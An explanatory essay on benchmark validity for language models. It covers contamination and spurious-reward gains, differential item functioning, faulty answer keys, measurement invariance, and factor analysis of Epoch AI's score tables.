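Part of the gain from random rewards may have come from the format of the prompts. Chat models receive text in a template that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not had the further training that makes a model familiar with this template. Wu and colleagues found that before any reinforcement learning it scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the template and 72.2% without it. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, random rewards raised its score from 49.4% to 70.8%, slightly less than the 72.2% it scored with neither the template nor reinforcement learning. Correct rewards raised it to 78.5%.

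The other models fit this explanation.

| Model | Without template | With template | Effect of random or wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2% | 50.6% | Large gains |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6% | 40.0% | Clear gains from wrong rewards |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 82.2% | Marginal gains |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6% | 38.8% | Little change or a loss |

The two models whose scores fell most with the template also gained most from spurious rewards. The template's effect on scores is construct-irrelevant variance, since the mathematics is the same with or without it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a related objection to several studies, including the one by Shao and colleagues. They argue that if training has improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least score higher than the untrained model does with a better prompt.

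This doesn't rule out memorization, because the template also made it harder for the model to recall memorized material. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions without the template and 20.2% with it. Training that adapted the model to the template could have restored both its recall and its mathematical skill.

### A way of working

Shao and colleagues think training reinforced an existing tendency to write code. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained Python, although the model could not run it and predicted the output itself. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

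Code does seem to help this model. When Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the untrained model's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same change lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, which may help explain why strengthening existing behavior didn't help other model families.

But writing code more often doesn't explain the whole gain. If every answer had contained code and 60.9% had been correct, the score would have risen by only 11.5 points. Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding wrong answers only when they contained no Python, and the model gained as much on MATH-500 as it had when they allowed code.

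When they changed the numbers in familiar questions, the model stayed accurate, which it could not have done by simply recalling the answers. When they retold the questions with a different story, it stopped writing code. The model may have seen many worked solutions to similarly worded problems and learned a method that it uses only when the wording is familiar. That would be a form of contamination, but less complete than memorising the answers.

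Other researchers report similar gains where contamination seems less likely. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models and argue that contamination cannot be the only cause. QwQ is also an Alibaba model and may share some of Qwen's training data, so the Llama result is stronger evidence. However, it conflicts with Shao and colleagues' results for Llama, and Chen, Li and colleagues cite a study in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that the gains depend on whether a model is already good at the task. Its examples include two sets of reasoning puzzles on which both Qwen and Llama were strong without any sign of contamination.

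### Looking for memory inside the model

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li et al., 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with spurious rewards. As training with wrong rewards continued, the model gave the correct MATH-500 answers higher probabilities but became worse at predicting the full text. On LiveMathBench, it still had difficulty predicting the correct answers. Llama and OLMo became worse at predicting both the answers and the full text.

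To find where the change happened, Yan and colleagues copied the trained model's internal activity into the untrained model, one layer at a time. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of stored answers. When they restored part of these layers to its original state, accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on the MATH-500 questions they considered leaked, but stayed at 70% on a sample from LiveMathBench.

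They also built a detector that weakens the neurons involved in recall only when a question appears to be memorised. The model had got 128 MATH-500 questions wrong before training and right afterwards. The detector intervened on 79 of these, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong again. The detector did not intervene on any of the 30 AIME 2025 questions or 100 LiveMathBench questions.

The difference between the benchmarks suggests that the training activated something specific to MATH-500. It is much less clear that memory produced most of the gain, because the intervention reversed only 15% of the new correct answers. Yan and colleagues also counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right immediately afterwards, which assumes the explanation they were testing. They classified MinervaMath questions the same way, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B had completed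 only 0.4% of the benchmark's questions in Wu and colleagues' test.

LiveMathBench scores also rose slightly, and the gains came on the same questions whichever reward the training used. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to present its solutions better, which would fit the template explanation.

### Statistical detectors

Methods that detect contamination automatically would let evaluators check many models and benchmarks without such detailed study. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three such methods, mainly on models whose exposure to the test material was known. All three methods use the probabilities a model assigns to a text.

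LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect questions with similar ones that the model has not seen. The test indicates contamination if the model predicts the suspect questions better than the unseen ones by more than chance would explain. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses another language model to write the comparison texts, so it needs no real unseen questions. CoDeC first shows the model another question from the same benchmark. This usually makes the next question easier to predict, but it helps less, or even hurts, if the model has already learned the material.

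The methods gave the right result in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. One test used OLMo 2, whose developers trained it on GSM8K's training questions but not on those of MMLU, a knowledge benchmark, or DROP, a reading benchmark. LLM Dataset Inference flagged the training questions of all three benchmarks as trained on, in all three sizes of the model. The false positives for MMLU and DROP probably arose because their training and test questions differ in difficulty or style. Overall, the method was right in 12 of 18 cases, while always answering "not trained on" would have been right in 15.

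CoDeC flagged every collection of text in the first set of tests, whether or not the model had trained on it, so it was right exactly half the time. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference needs more text than most benchmarks contain. It was right in 12 of 32 cases with 2,000 documents per collection, and in 23 of 32 when the model that generated the comparison texts had trained on nearly the full collections. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot replace openness about training data.

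### A gain on one benchmark and none on its neighbour

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to half of benchmark A and none of benchmark B, and solves 40% of the other problems on each. At first it gets half of the memorised problems right by recalling their answers, so it scores 45% on A and 40% on B. If training raises that share to 90% and changes nothing else, it will score 65% on A and still 40% on B. The 20-point gain would look like progress in mathematics to anyone who tested the model only on A.

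The same scores could arise without a leak. For example, half of A's problems might be easier to solve by writing code, and training might make the model write code more often. A gap between two benchmarks is therefore not enough to identify contamination. A completion test helps distinguish the two explanations, because writing code more often would not help a model reproduce the missing words of a question.

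AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 are the closest thing here to a possibly leaked test and a comparable clean one, since they are the same competition a year apart. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the shortened 2024 questions and none of those from 2025. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 exam and no more than 4.5 on the 2025 exam. A leak would produce this pattern, and there is no obvious reason for the template or a coding habit to matter more on one exam than the other. But each exam has only 30 questions, so 20% is six questions, and the 2025 exam may have been harder.

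A more decisive experiment would train two copies of the same model, one with MATH-500 in its data and one without, and then give both random rewards.

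## Test questions that are harder for some test-takers of equal ability

Developers rarely release two copies of a model that differ only in whether they were trained on a benchmark. Evaluators can instead compare existing models that may have been trained on a question with models that cannot have been. But if the first group does better on the question, its models may just be more capable. Exam designers have the same problem when one group of pupils does better than another on a question, so they compare pupils of equal ability. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is easier for members of one group than for equally able members of another.

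### An invented example

To calculate the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, a common DIF statistic, researchers sort test-takers into bands by ability and compare the groups within each band. Suppose 200 models answer one item, and half of them may have seen it in training.

| Ability band | Group | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Possibly exposed | 30 | 20 |
| Low | Others | 15 | 35 |
| High | Possibly exposed | 45 | 5 |
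| High | Others | 35 | 15 |

In each band, let A and B be the numbers of possibly exposed models that got the item right and wrong, C and D the same numbers for the other models, and N the total. The odds ratio is

α = Σ(A·D / N) / Σ(B·C / N)

where Σ means adding up the bands. The top comes to 10.5 + 6.75 = 17.25 and the bottom to 3 + 1.75 = 4.75, so α is 3.63. At equal ability, the possibly exposed models have about 3.6 times the odds of a right answer. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF.

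Test designers often convert the ratio to the delta scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35, which gives about −3.0 here. The minus sign means that the item favours the possibly exposed group. Under the usual cut-offs, given in *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025), an effect smaller than 1 in either direction is negligible, and one of 1.5 or more is large if it is also significantly greater than 1. The effect here counts as large, with a standard error of about 0.8.

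Matching models on ability matters because a large raw gap can arise without any DIF. Suppose 30% of weak models and 80% of strong ones answer an item correctly, whichever group they belong to. If 80 of the 100 possibly exposed models are strong, but only 20 of the 100 others are, then 70% of the first group and 40% of the second will get the item right, even though the odds ratio between the groups is exactly 1 among models of equal ability.

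The result depends on how accurately the matching score measures ability. Suppose half of a test's items leaked, and exposure helps a model on each leaked item as much as one extra unit of ability would. The exposed models' total scores rise by the equivalent of about half a unit, so the evaluator compares them with more able models. The leaked items then look only half a unit easier for the exposed models, and the clean items look half a unit harder. If every item had leaked, the evaluator would find no DIF.

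Evaluators therefore need to match the groups on anchor items, which work the same way for both. They often look for anchors by purification, in which they test every item, drop those with DIF from the matching score, and test again. Purification can fail when most items favour the same group, because the biased items then dominate the matching score.

### Students and chatbots

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) compared people with six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The comparison used a 22-question high-school chemistry test taken by 931 students, and 40 quantitative questions from a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. Each chatbot took each test 20 times.

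The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 17 of the chemistry items and 29 of the entrance exam items. Logistic regression, which predicts the chance of a right answer from a test-taker's group and score on the other items, flagged 10 on each test. To check for false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of people and repeated the analysis 50 times. The Mantel-Haenszel method sometimes flagged many items. Logistic regression flagged none on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, its frequent false alarms came from three items that correlated weakly with the rest. Zeinfeld and colleagues therefore recommend removing such items and then using logistic regression.

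For all 20 items that both methods flagged, the paper's tables show opposite groups as favored, so one table probably has its labels reversed. The logistic regression results are consistent with the raw chemistry scores. The table below shows the eight flagged chemistry items that two subject experts discussed.

| What the item required | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that salt consists of ions, not atoms | 56% | 87% |
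| Tracking concentration through several steps | 43% | 92% |
| Applying conservation of mass | 48% | 98% |
| Assigning oxidation states | 37% | 80% |
| Interpreting solutions and particle diagrams (item 6) | 92% | 48% |
| Interpreting solutions and particle diagrams (item 7) | 97% | 67% |
| Calculating a mass from a gas volume | 83% | 46% |
| Comparing gas volumes under the same conditions | 78% | 37% |

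Students averaged 71% on the whole test and the chatbots 76%, so these differences barely show in the totals. The experts concluded that chatbots were relatively good at applying formal rules and avoiding common misconceptions, but relatively bad at reading diagrams, picking up subtle wording and carrying out long calculations.

The explanation about long calculations is doubtful, because the concentration problem also takes several steps and the chatbots did very well on it. The experts knew which group each item favoured and did not examine unflagged items, which may contain just as many diagrams or subtle phrases. The statistics also understate the uncertainty, because they treat repeated runs of six chatbots as separate test-takers, although runs of the same chatbot tend to make the same mistakes.

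### The same questions in another language

Translated benchmarks let researchers compare the same models on the same items in two languages. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard did this in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) with about 100 models of under 20 billion parameters. They used MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school math problems in 11 languages, and 400 questions from the knowledge benchmark MMLU in seven languages.

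They estimated every item's difficulty separately in each language. They chose as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages, and used these to estimate how much harder the whole test was in, say, Swahili than in English. An item showed differential item functioning (DIF) if its difficulty changed by significantly more or less than that.

On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items showed DIF relative to English. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM, at 63%. For a typical flagged item, the shift was large enough to change the chance of a right answer by about 38 percentage points. These DIF rates exclude the anchor items. If none of the anchors have DIF, the share of all items with DIF is about 36% for MGSM and 24% for MMLU.

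Using the same models in both groups removes some differences between the groups but creates other problems. A model may be less able in Swahili than in English, and only the anchors can separate this weakness from a badly translated question. Dhar and colleagues chose anchors that were stable in the same data they then tested, so an error in the data could affect both the choice of anchors and the test. The uncertainty is also hard to calculate. A model that solves a problem in English is more likely to solve it in Swahili, which makes the comparison more precise than one between unrelated groups. But many models are built from the same few base models, so 100 models provide less evidence than 100 independent test-takers would.

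Differences in discrimination (how sharply an item separates stronger models from weaker ones) may explain some of the flags. The DIF test assumed all items have the same discrimination. Suppose models are two units less able in Swahili and the anchors have a discrimination of 1. The log-odds of a right answer then fall by 2 on the anchors but by 3 on an item with a discrimination of 1.5. That item would look mistranslated even if its translation was perfect.

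DIF between languages undermines claims that models reason worse in one language than in another, because translation may have changed how difficult the questions are. It affects rankings within a language less, because every model answers the same translation. When Dhar and colleagues selected half of the MGSM items using one language, those items ranked new models in almost the same order as the full test in another language, with a median correlation of .949.

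### Model families and near ties

Differential item functioning (DIF) between model families can change a ranking, because models from different families are ranked on the same leaderboard. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) compared five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) on five benchmarks, using answers from 1,823 to 5,000 models per benchmark.

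Many of these models are closely related, and one owner may have published several nearly identical versions, so Zheng and Yang kept all of an owner's models in the same half of the data. They used one half to find the items with the least DIF between families, scored the other half on those items alone, then swapped the halves. They also matched models on 8 to 128 statistical dimensions, so that a family's general strength in one kind of question would not automatically count as DIF.

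They then took pairs of models from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point and counted how many pairs changed order on the low-DIF items. For comparison, they repeated the count on random item sets of the same length, with a similar mix of subjects and difficulty.

| Benchmark | Order reversed on low-DIF items | Order reversed on random items (median) |
|---|---|---|
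| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

Among all pairs of models from different families, including those with scores far apart, only 2.5% to 4.2% changed order. Family DIF is therefore unlikely to explain a twenty-point lead, but on four of the five benchmarks it could easily determine which model leads when the gap is less than one point. No family gained consistently from the change of items.

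Differences between families cannot explain all of the effect. On the same four benchmarks, near-tied models from the same family also changed order about 10 percentage points more often on the low-DIF items than on random ones. The reversals do not show that the new order is correct, because the removed items may have tested something the benchmark should cover.

### When the correct answer matters more than the question

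Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, looked for items that suit particular models, without sorting the models into groups first. They analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. LSIRM, short for latent space item response model, places models and items on a two-dimensional map and calculates the log-odds of a right answer as

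log(p / (1 − p)) = θ + β − distance

Here p is the chance of a right answer, θ is the model's overall ability and β is the item's easiness. The distance is between the model's and the item's positions on the map. For a given θ and β, a model is more likely to solve an item that is closer to it.

Items from the same task often clustered by their correct answers. The Web of Lies task, for example, has 250 yes-or-no logic puzzles. The model BgGPT solved all 122 puzzles whose answer was "yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "no". Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. A program that always gave the same answer could produce either pattern, so the similar scores of 49% and 51% are not evidence that the two models reason equally badly.

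Answer preferences can also hide large differences between better models. A version of Microsoft's Phi-3 solved 3,253 items and a version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 3,239, but on 2,158 items only one model was right. Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model gained or lost because of which answers happened to be correct. When they removed this effect from the scores, the Phi-3 model fell from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek-R1 model rose from 344th to 97th. The median change among all 1,348 models was 61 places.

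Such an adjustment can make a ranking worse. In a separate test on four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues ranked 17 models by the option labels they chose (A, B, C and so on), and again by the option text they chose when shown no labels. The two rankings correlated at .98, but the correlation fell to .88 after an adjustment for label preferences. Questions with different correct answers may also differ in content, so removing an apparent preference for "yes" can also remove some real skill.

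### Bias or a second ability

Maeda and Lu's results show why a flagged item may be sound. They trained a language model to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 English and mathematics questions written for American state tests, then identified the words that most influenced its predictions. They did this for eight pairs of groups, such as girls and boys, or English learners and other students.

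A few of the words could point to bias. For instance, questions containing the names John, Karen or Aaron tended to favour white students. But many of the words were ordinary terms from the subjects, such as "summarize" and "equation". "Summarize" tended to appear in writing questions, which favoured girls. Most of the test consists of other questions, so the total score mainly reflects other skills. If girls write better than boys with the same total score, writing questions will show DIF even though writing is part of what the test should measure.

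These word associations are only suggestive. The predictions explained between 4% and 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on which groups were compared. A word may also just appear alongside whatever makes a question easier, and some influential words, such as "a" and "two", had no obvious connection to either group.

The same thing can happen with an AI benchmark. Suppose a reasoning benchmark has 90 mathematics problems and 10 programming problems, and one developer trains heavily on code. Its models will do better on the programming problems than other models with the same total score, and a DIF test may flag all ten. The DIF figures would be the same whatever the designers wanted to measure, so they can't settle whether to delete the ten. Deleting them would leave out part of the construct if the designers wanted to measure reasoning in both subjects, but if they wanted to measure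 only mathematics, the programming problems add construct-irrelevant variance and should go.

An evaluator could help separate the explanations by matching models on a different set of programming problems as well as on mathematics. If the flags disappear, the developer's models are probably better at programming in general. If one problem is still unusually easy for them, a leak becomes more likely, and the evaluator could look for further evidence by testing whether the models can complete the problem's wording.

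### Wrong answer keys

Patterns of right and wrong answers can also expose faulty questions. On a test of a single ability, models that get one question right should tend to get the others right. If strong models fail a question that weak ones pass, the answer key may be wrong. Truong, Tu and colleagues applied this idea to nine benchmarks in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025). Reviewers examined the 50 questions in each benchmark whose results agreed least with the rest. In one benchmark, 84% of these questions were flawed, the highest share among the nine.

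Some questions were ambiguous, some had wrong answer keys, and others were sound but scored incorrectly. In one GSM8K problem, the scoring program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A Thai exam question lost its correct answer because software misread the Thai numeral for seven as a three. In a safety benchmark, one prompt used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that wrote about an actual bird got better scores.

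Such faults alone can make benchmarks disagree. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before reviewers revised the benchmark and second afterwards. Anyone who compared the model's original result with its result on a different mathematics test might have concluded that it was good at one kind of mathematics and bad at another.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for wrong keys in seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models. They added two numbers to the usual item response formula:

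P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is ability, b is difficulty and a is discrimination. The new numbers are c, the chance that a very weak model matches the answer key, and d, the chance that a very strong one does. For a sound item, d should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, stronger models increasingly choose the true answer and lose the point, so d should be close to 0. Land and Bikel fitted each item under both assumptions and flagged it if d = 0 matched the results better.

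Of the 874 items this method flagged, 81% had a wrong answer key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag. When Land and Bikel set aside items with no single best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious had wrong keys. GPT-5.4 made these judgements using the outputs of several other strong models. If all these models make the same mistake, the audit could count a correct key as wrong.

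Many errors came from rules that labelled answers automatically, and others from questions reused from older benchmarks. Copied errors can make two benchmarks agree for a bad reason, because a model that loses points to a wrong answer key on one will also lose them on the other.

Wrong answers in a benchmark's key can provide evidence of contamination, because a model that repeatedly matches them may have learned from the key. Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to judge the quality of answers, matched the key on 78% of the detected errors, while similar models matched it on 38%. Land and Bikel could not tell whether the model had trained on the benchmark questions or whether its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

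Audits like these need many different models. Truong and colleagues found more flaws as they added models and organisations, and recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, audited 41,871 items with only 12 models, so they estimated four properties of each item from 12 right-or-wrong results. Their estimates stayed fairly stable when they changed the set of items, but they used the same 12 models each time.

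Like DIF, the audits can flag a question that isn't faulty, because a question that requires a second ability can also produce an unusual pattern of results. Someone still has to read the flagged questions.

### Tests built for people

DIF concerns single items. Measurement invariance makes a similar demand of a whole test: test-takers with the same level of the construct should have the same chances of each result, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write this as

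F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where X is the set of answers, ξ (xi) is the construct, y is a particular level of it, g is the group and F is the distribution of the answers. Once the level of the construct is known, the group should add no information about the answers.

Psychologists usually check weaker versions of this condition. They treat the answer to each item as a baseline, plus the construct multiplied by a number called the loading, plus random error. Metric invariance requires the loadings to be the same in both groups, and scalar invariance requires the same baselines as well. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) explains that an item whose loading differs between groups carries different weight in each, and that without scalar invariance the groups' total scores are not directly comparable.

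Sühr and colleagues argue that AI evaluators routinely skip these checks. Designers choose and calibrate the questions in a human test using people's answers, so a model's score doesn't automatically mean the same thing as a person's. They compare testing models this way to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number that doesn't measure a heart rate.

Personality questionnaires give the clearest evidence for their argument. These contain pairs of opposed statements, and a person who agrees with one usually disagrees with the other. According to *GYROval* (2026), Meyer and colleagues gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models and found that agreement with statements and with their opposites correlated between +.61 and +.81. In people, the correlations were between −.69 and −.82. The models mostly tended to agree with everything or disagree with everything.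 *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites research in which models' answers to a questionnaire also failed to show the five personality traits it finds in people, even when a standard measure of reliability looked acceptable.

Sühr and colleagues extend the argument to comparisons between models. MMLU has 1,763 questions about law and 303 about chemistry, so training a model on law will raise its average score more than training it equally well on chemistry. They write that it would be absurd to say the extra legal training had increased the model's general intelligence.

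A poor fit may reflect how researchers ask the questions. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends redesigning the test for models instead of abandoning the construct. This argument is more persuasive for mathematics than for personality, because a model can't do well on varied mathematics problems by agreeing with everything. Tests with correct answers still need care, as the yes-or-no puzzles in Web of Lies show.

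The evidence needed depends on the comparison. Giving a model a percentile among people, as was done for GPT-4 on the bar exam, requires the test to work the same way for people and models, and Zeinfeld and colleagues' chemistry results give reason to doubt that such tests do. Comparing two models only requires the test to work the same way for both.

Sühr and colleagues accept part of this reply, agreeing that benchmarks are useful for ranking models and that rankings often hold on a new set of test questions even when the scores change. But they argue that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, a condition that models from competing developers rarely meet. Zheng and Yang's results are more encouraging. When they scored models from five families on half of the items, the overall order changed little. However, those items came from the same benchmarks, so the result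 doesn't show that the order would hold on a different test.

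## Epoch AI's score table: one general ability and a smaller second pattern

Leaderboards often give each model a single overall score, which makes sense only if results on different benchmarks mostly rise and fall together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a table of scores covering dozens of benchmarks. Greg Burnham analysed it in Epoch's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published in late 2025, and found one strong pattern, in which some models were better than others at nearly everything, and a much weaker one that separated Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's.

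### Finding patterns in a table of scores

Suppose four models take two mathematics tests and two agentic tests, which involve multi-step tasks, here on websites and a computer desktop.

| Model | Algebra | Geometry | Websites | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 15 | 45 | 35 |
| B | 35 | 45 | 15 | 25 |
| C | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 |
| D | 85 | 75 | 65 | 55 |

All the tests correlate positively with one another. The two mathematics tests correlate at .90, and so do the two agentic tests, but a mathematics test and an agentic test correlate at only .52 or .62. The table seems to contain a general pattern across all the tests and a smaller one that separates mathematics from agentic tests.

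Principal component analysis (PCA) measures both. It first finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, called the first component. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always produce more variation. In this table, the first component gives every test a weight of 0.5. After we subtract each test's average of 50, model C scores 0.5 × (5 + 15 + 25 + 35) = 40. D also scores 40, while A and B score −40. The first component accounts for 76% of the variance in the table.

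PCA then finds a second component, a weighted sum that must be uncorrelated with the first. Its weights are +0.5 for the mathematics tests and −0.5 for the agentic tests, so B and D score +20 and A and C score −20. It accounts for 19% of the variance, and a third component accounts for the last 5%.

C's score on the second component is negative, even though C did better than B on both mathematics tests, because C is weaker at mathematics than its overall level would suggest. When all the weights in the first component are positive, every later component must have some negative weights, so a minus sign is partly a result of how the components are calculated.

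The components also don't show which abilities the models have. The table is equally consistent with one general ability plus a leaning towards mathematics or agentic work, and with a mathematical ability and an agentic ability that correlate .60.

Factor analysis, a close relative of PCA, treats each score as a shared factor multiplied by a loading, plus a part that belongs to that test alone. With a single factor, a test's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of .9 and .8 should correlate at .72. If they correlate much more strongly, they share something besides the factor.

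PCA finds components even in random numbers, because it picks whichever combination happens to vary most. Parallel analysis estimates how large these chance components are. The analyst runs PCA on many random tables of the same size and keeps only the real components that are larger than their random counterparts. If ten benchmarks were unrelated, each component would hold 10% of the variance with unlimited models. By chance, the largest would hold about 15% with 156 models, about 25% with 20, and often more than half with only four. A real table as small as the invented one would therefore prove little.

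### What Epoch AI found

Burnham used benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. If a model had several reasoning settings, he kept its best score on each benchmark. He converted the scores to log-odds, which makes a rise from 90% to 95% count nearly four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%.

PCA needs a complete table, but few models had scores on every benchmark. Burnham filled each gap with an average from the five models whose other scores were most similar, giving the closest models the most weight.

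The first component explained about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even. The largest were .30 for GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions), .29 for Aider polyglot (code editing) and .28 for a mock AIME. SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) had a weight of .23, and FrontierMath Tier 4 (the hardest part of a research-level mathematics benchmark) had .19.

The second component was only borderline in the parallel analysis. Seven benchmarks made up just over 80% of it, measured by their squared weights.

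| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | .42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer's screen and menus | .37 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −.35 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer's screen and menus | .35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | .33 |
| VPCT | Understanding physics from pictures | −.28 |
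| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −.26 |

Burnham first took a high score on this component to mean that a model was good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague looked at the list and said, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores were the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The five with the lowest were all OpenAI models: GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of GPT-4o, and o4-mini.

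GPT-4o-mini is a small model and is weak at research mathematics. It is probably at the mathematics end because it did worse on agentic tasks than its other scores would suggest. The component may therefore describe a difference between two companies' models better than it describes a trade-off between agentic work and mathematics.

Burnham's method of filling gaps in the table may have exaggerated both patterns. A score filled in from similar models will tend to agree with the rest of the table, which strengthens the general component. The models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models, which strengthens the family pattern. If the random tables in the parallel analysis had no gaps to fill, they would not have reproduced either effect, and the test would have been too easy for the real components to pass. This matters mainly for borderline components, and little for one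 that explains half of the variance.

### Putting every benchmark on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the general pattern into a single scale for models from different years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, sets out the method. It predicts each score as

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

This is the item response formula applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single item. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to an item's discrimination. On that paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, they should score about 17%, 28% and 93%.

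The method can compare two models even if they have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model took benchmarks 1 and 2, a newer one took 2 and 3, and the newest took 3 and 4. Benchmark 2 links the first pair of models and benchmark 3 links the second, so the software can estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four fifths of the table was empty, but the method uses only the scores that exist.

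The zero point and the units are arbitrary. The predictions stay the same if you add 1 to every capability and difficulty, or if you halve them all and double the slopes. For its public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The current version also uses Bayesian statistics to estimate the uncertainty in each value, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

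The single capability number predicted scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Some of its errors were systematic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google had optimised their models for different things.

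The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight without adding any new information about the models. Adding several more computer-use benchmarks would raise the index of any model that is especially good at using computers.

### Agreement within and across subjects

Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", then calculated how similarly each pair ranked the models. The median correlation was .79 for pairs in the same category and .68 for pairs in different ones.

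Epoch's data page is inconsistent about which of these two figures is which. Its summary gives .79 for pairs within a category, but its description of the analysis gives .68. The summary is almost certainly right, because it also describes correlations across categories as "nearly as high" as those within them, so the figure across categories should be the lower one. The page also gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another.

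A difference of .11 is small, which fits Desai and colleagues' finding that reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another. But the "other" category contains benchmarks with no subject in common, which could lower the measured agreement within categories and make the difference look smaller than it is.

The individual correlations are also uncertain. Some pairs of benchmarks may share as few as five models, and with that few, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a rank correlation of .7 or more about 12% of the time. A wide spread of models can also raise a correlation. One of Epoch's benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any sensible test would rank those two the same way.

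### Why studies count different numbers of factors

Other researchers have found different numbers of factors in language models' scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) found three. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found one general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found one, which accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

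| Benchmark | Loading |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | .943 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | .926 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | .922 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | .875 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | .870 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | .861 |
| Terminal-Bench (working in a terminal) | .834 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | .825 |
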